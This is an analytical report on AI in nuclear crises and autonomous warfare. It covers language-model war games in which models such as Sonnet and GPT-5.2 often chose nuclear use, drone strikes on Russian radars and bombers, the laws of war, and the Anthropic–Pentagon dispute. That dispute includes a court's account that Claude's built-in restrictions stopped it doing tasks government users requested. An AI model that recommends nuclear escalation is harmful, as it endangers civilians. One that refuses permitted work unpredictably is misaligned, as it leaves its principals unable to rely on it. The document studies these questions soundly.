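| Touchent, in English | Advises a country that is winning against an opponent without nuclear weapons | Launched in all 30 runs |

The rules explain much of this. In Touchent's game, launching guaranteed victory and carried no penalty, so a model that followed the instruction to win had no reason to hold back unless it brought up the victims unprompted. In Payne's game, the opponent could strike back, but the score counted only territory and forces. Threats against cities also gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded the first side to use one. The models did not see the scores, but they saw how much territory changed hands after each turn.

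The number of decisions matters as well. Payne counted a model as having reached the tactical level if it did so once in a whole game, and an average game lasted about 16 turns. If a model has a probability p of choosing nuclear use on each turn, and the turns are independent, it will do so at least once in 16 turns with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If turns are independent, a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in 28% of 16-turn games, and one with a 10% chance would use them in 81%. A model could therefore look restrained in a test with single questions and still use nuclear weapons in about a quarter of long games. The turns are not actually independent, because one side's escalation tends to provoke the other's, an effect that Jensen's single questions don't measure.

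The role a prompt assigns also affects a model's choices. Describing a leader as unpredictable, proud and tolerant of risk encourages the moves such a character would make in a novel or a strategy game. Payne's models kept their own tendencies whichever leader they played, which suggests that the character was not the only influence. Touchent used a board-game setting because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore describe a model's moves in a game, and an official who asked the same model directly might get a refusal.

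These experiments, like war games with people, had no real stakes, but human players can imagine their own families being killed in an attack. Payne suggests that fear may help sustain the taboo against nuclear use, and that the taboo may be weaker in models because they lack fear. He also notes that models are trained on Cold War writings that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test either.

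### Advice to leaders

The inconsistency of the answers is the most direct reason for caution when using such a model as an adviser. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An aide who asks once has a 20% chance of getting that recommendation and may not realise that the model usually gives a different answer. If aides in five offices each ask once, independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets it and may then argue for it in a meeting. Asking several times and reporting all the answers would expose the inconsistency with little extra effort.

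The choice of model could matter as much as the choice of a human adviser, but leaders know their advisers and may not know which model a staff officer used. In Touchent's test with the two sides evenly matched, Sonnet launched in 93% of the English runs and Opus in none, although the same company makes both. The person who writes the prompt may also get a more aggressive recommendation by adding that time is running out or that the nation's survival is at stake, without changing any facts about the crisis.

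A model's fluent reasoning does not show that its advice is sound. GPT-5.2 described tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Payne's models also tended to misjudge their opponents at the worst moments. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but just before the attack it still predicted only another threat.

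Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. This could happen even if no leader followed the advice, because an option that appears on every list starts to look standard. This is speculation, because none of these experiments gave a model's advice to real officials and measured whether they changed their minds. Officials might instead distrust a machine that recommended a nuclear threat and become more cautious.

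The experiments are a poor guide to how systems in military use would behave. Those systems combine a commercial model with their own instructions, classified documents and tools, and the model may have had further training. Any of these could make the advice better or worse, which is why Jensen and colleagues want each complete system tested separately. An officer is also more likely to ask for a summary of the evidence than for a decision on nuclear war, and a test that counts launches would not detect a slanted summary.

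The newest models in these nuclear tests are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Touchent tested on 1 March 2026. By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released more capable models, and there seems to be no published test of those in a nuclear crisis. Newer models may keep some of the older ones' habits. Payne found that his models behaved much as earlier ones from the same companies had in a simpler game about cooperation, where Google's were ruthless and OpenAI's too trusting. But the gap between Sonnet and Opus, both made by Anthropic, shows that knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict what it will recommend.

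A more useful experiment would give officers a realistic crisis and let half of them consult the system they actually use. Researchers could compare the two groups' decisions and how often each group checked the original evidence. Armed forces could run the experiment on classified networks without publishing the details, and repeat it whenever a supplier changed the model.

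## How drones and fast software could turn a conventional war nuclear

A conventional war between nuclear-armed states could become nuclear without either side planning it, and drones and AI might contribute in three ways. Automated weapons on both sides could react to each other before people can intervene. Cheap drones could strike nuclear forces or the radars that warn of an attack. AI that finds hidden missiles or submarines could make a government fear that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. The evidence is strongest for drone strikes, because Ukraine has attacked Russian bombers and warning radars, although Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The evidence for the other two dangers comes mainly from war games and projections.

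### Automated forces that react to each other

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drones and uncrewed boats. One navy's drone mistakes an approaching boat for an attacker and sinks it. The other navy's software fires back at the nearest drones, and the first navy's software returns fire. By the time an officer has worked out what happened, a crewed ship is on fire and both governments are considering strikes on each other's radars and command centres. If either side attacks sites that also serve nuclear forces, the other may think a nuclear strike is coming.

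How far such a clash escalates depends on both the speed of each response and its size. In a hypothetical clash, each side takes ten seconds to answer an attack and fires 20% more shots than it received. If officers need five minutes to intervene, an opening attack of ten shots leads to a volley of about 2,400 after 30 answers (10 × 1.2³⁰), unless the ammunition runs out first. If each side instead fires 20% fewer shots than it received, the clash quickly dies out.

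*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this kind of feedback to the flash crashes that trading software can cause. In the best-known crash, on 6 May 2010, an automated program sold a very large number of stock-index futures in an already nervous market. High-speed trading programs bought the futures and quickly resold them to each other, and many other traders withdrew. The Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then regained most of the sudden drop within about half an hour. Because the programs caused the damage together, testing each one alone might not have revealed the danger, and the same could be true of weapons.

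During the stock market crash, an automatic rule paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. In a war between two countries, nobody can pause both sides or undo the sinking of a ship. But war is less likely to escalate suddenly in other ways, because drones take time to reach their targets and people still have to order a nuclear launch, unless a country has automated its retaliation. A "flash war" could therefore destroy many ships in minutes but would probably become nuclear only if frightened leaders then decided to use nuclear weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) argues that faster fighting could leave leaders less time for the careful thought that might hold them back.

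### War games with human players

RAND, an American research organisation, explored this danger in a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all of them had autonomous systems. The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. People died in the game, and the first deaths sharply raised the tension. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring.

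Giving weapons more autonomy is a risky way to show resolve, because it also makes a country less able to hold back. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A single exploratory game can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a newer, more controlled exercise, held in 2023. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups, one that knew how advanced Purple's military AI was and one that knew only that Purple had some. The crisis began with a stand-off and moved on to limited missile strikes. In the last round, Purple launched large conventional attacks on Green's warning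 radars, satellites and bomber bases.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. But in the last round, the players who knew less about Purple's AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They hoped that using more force would make up for what they didn't know and end the crisis.

CSIS concludes that AI does not inherently cause escalation, though it does not rule out a flash war. The exercise is weak evidence about machine speed, because people chose all of Green's moves and Purple followed a script, so no software reacted to other software. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the exercise had no crisis without AI for comparison. CSIS also argues that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of software that forecasts wars, but a drone can shoot at an approaching missile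 without predicting whether there will be a war.

One side may be able to reduce the danger by itself. Breaking Defense reports that participants in a game run by two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China rejects or breaks them. In the invented example, if one side answers with 20% more shots and the other with 20% fewer, each pair of answers multiplies the volley by 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8), so the clash slowly shrinks.

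### The attack on the Armavir radar

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a radar station at Armavir in south-western Russia. Its two radars have a range of about 6,000 kilometres, according to RFE/RL, and form part of Russia's early-warning system for nuclear missiles. A satellite image in The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) shows substantial damage to one of the radar buildings. Liang (2024) reports in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* that a second attack hit the site of another warning radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, but that satellite images showed no damage to the radar. Neither account mentions AI.

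A Ukrainian intelligence source said that Ukraine attacked the stations because they monitored its forces in the south. Liang cites calculations by nuclear policy expert James Acton that cast doubt on this claim. Because of the Earth's curvature, Armavir could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and could rarely detect drones or aircraft. Orsk faces Kazakhstan and is even less likely to have helped Russia in the war. Still, Ukraine had begun firing American ballistic missiles at Crimea that April, so a Ukrainian commander might sincerely have seen Armavir as a conventional target. Russia could see an attack on the same radar as preparation for a nuclear strike.

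The damage could also have made a false alarm harder to dismiss, because Russia may, according to The War Zone, have lost overlapping coverage in some areas. Russia has few warning satellites to fall back on. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wrote in December 2025 that only one appeared to be working, although he later suggested that others might not be dead.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of failing to prevent the attacks. Washington had already told Ukraine it was worried. Russia made no nuclear response, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning* lists both Armavir radars as operational in 2026.

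### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked four Russian airbases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia and launched from lorries. Two of the bases were more than 1,600 kilometres from Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* counted damaged aircraft in early satellite images and videos. *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) gave minimum figures for the losses nine days after the attack.

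| Source | Estimated losses |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 aircraft hit, at least 13 of them destroyed |
| CSIS | At least 8 Tu-95 and 3 Tu-22M3 bombers and 2 A-50 radar aircraft destroyed or damaged |
| Starchak | At least 7 Tu-95MS bombers, several Tu-22M3s and at least 1 A-50 destroyed |

Accounts differ on the role AI played. CSIS says the drones found and struck aircraft independently, using AI trained to recognise them. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025), Podvig says the drones' operators reportedly selected the targets themselves. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* says Ukrainian operatives launched the drones remotely over Russia's mobile-phone network, so a link to operators existed at least at launch. CSIS and Podvig could both be partly right if the drones used terminal guidance to hit aircraft that operators had chosen. Either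 way, smuggling the drones close to the bases probably mattered more than the AI.

The attack hurt Russia's air force, which gets only about one new strategic bomber a year, according to Starchak. It did much less harm to Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. CSIS estimates that about 65 bombers have a strategic nuclear role and account for 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads. If those warheads are spread evenly across the bombers, losing eight bombers would remove the means of delivering about 72 of them, or 2.5% of all Russia's strategic warheads.

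Russia's public reaction was muted. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would respond, and Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to help stop further escalation. But CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Russian policy allows nuclear use after an attack on important sites if losing them would disrupt a nuclear response. CSIS thinks Spiderweb met this condition. Podvig disagrees because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation, which relies mainly on missiles on land and in submarines. The attack affected only a small share of warheads, which fits his reading. The policy also permits a nuclear response without requiring one.

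Russia also had little reason to think a nuclear attack was under way, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. In an analysis for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig argued that Russia would probably retaliate only after confirming nuclear explosions on its territory. If he is right, damage to a warning radar puts less pressure on Russian leaders to launch quickly than it would under a policy of launching on warning.

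Ukraine's choice of targets probably helped too. Podvig notes that Ukraine seems to have hit only the types of bomber that were attacking it and to have spared the Tu-160, which reportedly was not being used in those attacks. Starchak argues that Russia had turned its bombers into conventional weapons by using them against Ukraine, so attacking them no longer risked nuclear retaliation.

An Atlantic Council analysis concludes from Spiderweb that people exaggerate the nuclear risk of conventional attacks. Two cases are too few to show this. If each attack had carried a 20% chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 64% chance that neither led to it. Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks, warns that Kyiv might wrongly infer it could also safely attack missile bases or submarines. Starchak thinks such attacks may follow, because the locations of missile sites and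 submarines in port are known.

Several reasons for Russia's restraint would disappear in a war with the United States. An attack on a radar could then be the start of a nuclear strike, and the attacker might also target submarines and missiles. Starchak asks how a country would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. Drones launched from a lorry inside Russia could belong to almost anyone, so Moscow might blame the wrong government.

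Russia has also reacted more strongly when it saw Western involvement. According to CSIS, Russia launched a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine after Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, describes a wider effort to make Russia's nuclear threats credible again, including a new doctrine that lowers the threshold for nuclear use.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

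A government can wait during a crisis if its second-strike force, the weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, is hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that AI able to track these weapons could start an arms race. A frightened government might also keep more missiles ready to fire or give more officers authority to launch them. Either step would make a mistaken launch more likely, and a rival could read the higher alert as preparation for an attack. Experts convened by RAND raised similar fears, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

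These warnings are projections. Systems such as Maven can already find vehicles in images, with many errors, but no one seems to have publicly demonstrated a system that continuously tracks a country's whole force of mobile missiles or submarines.

Tracking a launcher is much harder than finding it, because a photograph shows only where it was. If the launcher drives at 40 km/h for the 30 minutes that a long-range missile takes to arrive, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres (less where a lack of roads limits its movement). A submarine moving at 10 km/h for a day could be anywhere in about 181,000 square kilometres of open sea. Submarine searches also depend heavily on sound. AI may pick out a faint engine from background noise, but only if a sensor received the sound.

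The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything. If 100 launchers each have a 95% chance of being found and destroyed, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.6%. That calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If all the launchers use the same type of radio, an attacker that learns to detect it could find them all.

The defender can use decoys, camouflage and tunnels. It can also move launchers under cloud cover, jam sensors or build quieter submarines. If a country adds 400 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to hit all 500 targets to be sure of hitting every launcher. Some countermeasures create their own dangers. For example, a crew that keeps radio silence to avoid detection may be harder for its own government to reach.

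A government cannot inspect its rival's software, so it may overestimate it and still raise its alert level over AI that does not work. Another RAND study found that a single technology is rarely decisive when deterrence fails, and that combinations are more dangerous. For example, if missile defences stopped 80% of the missiles fired from those five surviving launchers, on average only one launcher's worth would get through.

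### Where drones and surveillance could calm a crisis

Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Similarly, after Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and Trump stressed that nobody had been on board.

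To test whether the crew makes the difference, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience. In each game, a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, while all three that lost an aircraft with four people on board did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were the three that lost a crewed aircraft. The sample is small, but the result fits the real cases and the change in RAND's game after the first deaths.

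The benefit could disappear if governments send drones on more dangerous missions because no crew is at risk. If 30% of shootdowns of crewed aircraft led to strikes but only 5% of drone shootdowns did, losing ten crewed aircraft would lead to three rounds of strikes on average, while losing 100 drones would lead to five. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated drone losses could provoke a stronger response. RAND's players thought crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, so replacing crews with drones could make the first attack more likely.

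Better surveillance can also reassure governments. If a satellite shows that a rival's bombers are still in their hangars, a government has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and drones that detect a build-up early give it time to prepare. Players in the CSIS exercise sent extra surveillance aircraft for this reason. They worried that Purple's warning software might wrongly classify the flights as preparations to attack, so they also wanted direct contact with Purple's leaders to explain the flights.

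## Law, national rules and the treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. Some governments and companies have also set their own limits. Since 2014, states have discussed new rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. In November 2026, they agreed to take two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

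### The rules of war and a drone that searches an area

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept its basic principles as customary law, which binds all states. A commander could order a drone that has no radio link after launch to strike any rocket launcher inside a certain square between 14:00 and 14:40.

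Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and must not use a weapon that they can't direct at a specific military target. A launcher is a lawful target, so the order itself looks lawful, but the detector may pick out the wrong object. In the earlier example of five military vehicles among 100 objects, 21% of the detector's alarms were wrong even with a strict threshold. The law sets no maximum error rate, and soldiers make mistakes too. But the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a commander who knows that about one alarm in five is wrong can hardly claim to have no doubt. Over a military compound, a far smaller share of the same detector's alarms would be wrong, so the legality of the attack depends partly on where the drone is used.

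Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose ten drones with the strict setting each destroy the first object they flag, on average about eight military vehicles and two civilian ones. If each wrong strike kills an average of 1.5 people, the commander should expect about three civilian deaths. A lawyer who treats the ten launches as one attack would weigh those deaths against the eight military vehicles and might approve. Another might treat each strike as a separate attack and object that destroying a farm lorry brings no military advantage to weigh against a death. The Protocol does not clearly settle which lawyer is right.

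The commander also has to make this estimate before launch, and it can go out of date. By 14:30, the launcher may have fired its last rocket and a family may have stopped beside it. A programmer can add a rule to abort if the camera detects people nearby, but a judgement of the launcher's military value that afternoon is much harder to program.

The third rule requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Launching a drone without a radio link is hard to justify if a link would work and an officer could check the picture. If jamming rules out a link, the commander can still choose a smaller search area, a shorter search time or a stricter threshold for identifying targets. Without a link, nobody can call off the drone after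 launch. Nobody can call off an artillery shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two at a place somebody chose, while a long-range drone may be searching for a target two hours after launch.

Autonomy could also make precautions easier. A drone has no crew to protect, so it can circle until civilians leave, and it can strike a single vehicle where artillery would hit the whole street. This is a good argument for drones designed to wait and abort, but a weak one for drones that attack the first thing they recognise.

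In Zaporizhzhia, the most serious legal problem was probably the human decision to send an armed drone to a petrol station. A petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object. It becomes a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. If this station did not meet both conditions, sending an armed drone there was unlawful, whether a pilot or software chose the propane tanks as the target.

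### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this rule. The United States has its own policy of reviewing weapons.

A lawyer can review a rifle once because it works much the same everywhere, but a target detector's accuracy depends on the weather, the enemy's decoys and civilian traffic. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its alarms are wrong, testers need about 300 alarms in a row without a mistake, and that result applies only to conditions like those in the test. A test in snow or in a crowded town would require another 300. Developers may also retrain the software every few weeks, and somebody has to decide which updates change the weapon enough to need a new review.

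The Pentagon wants faster legal reviews of weapons used against drones. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said these reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials may grant interim approvals. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a new version. It is unclear whether the 10-day limit changed. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a net or a jammer, but it would be very little for a learning system that selects aircraft to shoot down over a city.

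### Who is responsible for a wrongful strike

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a death caused by an autonomous weapon, so using these weapons would be wrong. If a drone destroyed a farm lorry and killed the driver, for example, the programmer would not have intended it, the commander might have ordered strikes only on launchers, and no court could punish the machine. Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in 2015. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or something close to it. Commanders can also be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but that rule does not cover drones, because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

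The best reply is that the commander chose the area, the time and the threshold and then launched the weapon. A commander who knew that one alarm in five would be wrong and still sent the drone down a busy road was reckless, and some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. The state is also responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Honest mistakes already go unpunished when people make them. American investigators found that the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 had followed the rules.

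This reply works well against the claim that nobody can ever be responsible, but it is weaker where each person made a small and defensible contribution. For example, a developer may have trained the detector on too few images of farm lorries, a tester may have skipped testing in snow, and an intelligence officer may have reported that the road was empty. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir denied responsibility for the data in its targeting software, which suggests how such a case might go. A drone that sends back no video also leaves less evidence of what anyone knew.

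The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime. That would help the driver's family more than an argument over intent. But the family would still have to find out whose drone it was, and the government responsible would have to be willing to pay.

### American policy

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate" human judgment but does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Most must pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before the weapon reaches troops. Supervised defensive weapons are exempt, but that exemption does not cover a drone that searches a road for launchers. The officials examine the testing plans, the legal review and whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its operator intended.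 The deputy defence secretary can waive these two reviews for urgent military needs. The Pentagon doesn't publish the results of the reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often weapons fail them.

In June 2026, a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and review it every year. No updated version seems to have become public by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would respond if the changes sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. His worry about troops is sensible, since errors by the Patriot missile system killed allied and American airmen.

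In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The latest public edition, which sets out the six-step targeting cycle, dates from 2018. A new chapter in the revised version describes an expected move from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", while warning of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current systems, so the reply does not necessarily contradict the chapter's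 account of future ones. The doctrine guides planners' preparations but does not replace the directive's reviews.

Hegseth is also building an organisation around such weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says his memo of 30 September set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The command is still a proposal, and its four-star commander would need the Senate's approval. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders set deadlines for the work in December. The project's office will try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. That could expose faults earlier, which would help if engineers have time to fix them, but officials with a deadline may also interpret a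 doubtful test result generously.

### Ukraine's rule

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026. The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. The ministry therefore seems to have a working rule but no detailed policy like the American one. The word "interception" also makes it unclear how the rule applies to drones that attack lorries.

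Ukraine's reported practice is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the requirement for a human decision. A former minister said that Ukraine had tested drones in Crimea that chose their own targets, and Hornet drones seem to do so routinely. Officials may regard tests as an exception, or count the order to search an area as the human decision.

Ukraine is under pressure to relax the rule because of jamming, the shortage of crews and Russia's own autonomous drones. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. He calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the AI. The experiments on automation bias support only part of his claim. The West Point cadets rejected most wrong advice, so a human check would still stop many errors if the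 person had time and independent information. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the magazine that there was clearly a need for clarity.

### Russia, China, Israel and Britain

| Country | Stated position | Reported use or development |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough | Drones that choose targets, including in Zaporizhzhia |
| China | Some autonomous weapons are "unacceptable" | A swarm of more than 200 drones under one soldier, according to state television |
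| Israel | Existing law is enough, and people make the key decisions | Software that proposes targets for human approval |
| Britain | Weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable | Targeting and decision-support software |

None of these four countries has published a review process as detailed as the American one. China's position may rule out very few weapons, though it sounds the strictest. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, an army could keep it out of this category by adding an off switch. The Zaporizhzhia drone might also fall outside the category, since nothing suggests that it learned in flight.

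Britain's phrase, also from 2022, has the opposite weakness. It could cover many weapons, but the government decides what is appropriate in each context. The Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified the Chinese swarm. In any case, planning a route around jamming is easier to justify than choosing whom to attack.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can restrict the military's use of its software by contract or by training a model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million deal to prototype advanced AI for the Pentagon, according to Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?*. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

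After the talks failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. He based the determination on two different laws. President Trump banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

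According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, objected to a private company inserting its opinions into the chain of command.

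The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure what the model would do. He reasoned that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term,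 not because of its views.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Seventeen former national security officials later argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards. The formal determination came four days after the announcement, which is consistent with their argument.

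Katsas identified a real technical problem, since a customer cannot easily predict when a trained model will refuse. But that unpredictability is a better reason to keep Claude out of a particular weapon than to remove it from all of the Pentagon's work. Anthropic itself wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, so in practice the designation mainly affects the other work Claude did.

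On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

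OpenAI has a similar limit and still works for the Pentagon. It said in July that its contracts rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted such a limit from OpenAI and not from the other company. The two limits are worded differently, and the Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI not to enforce its terms through the model.

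Such limits may become harder to negotiate. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It also limits suppliers' ability to disable, degrade or materially modify a system after delivery, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains.

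Even a firm refusal by every large AI company would have little effect on drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, because an army can train, without help from Anthropic or OpenAI, the small recognition program such a drone needs. The companies have more influence over software at headquarters, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

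### The talks in Geneva

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It regulates particular weapons through protocols, and one from 1995 banned blinding lasers before any army was known to have used them in war. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. If each of 128 countries independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass just 28% of the time. According to the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A protocol from 2003 deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.)

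Informal discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2014, and an official group of experts took over in 2017. In 2019, states endorsed 11 non-binding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2023, states told the group to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The experts agreed on a text in early September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. It defines autonomous weapons and sets out what limits should apply to them, but it was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not judge how strict those limits would be.

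Supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations on an instrument in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, Anews reports. This put political pressure on opponents, but a General Assembly resolution cannot compel the CCW to negotiate.

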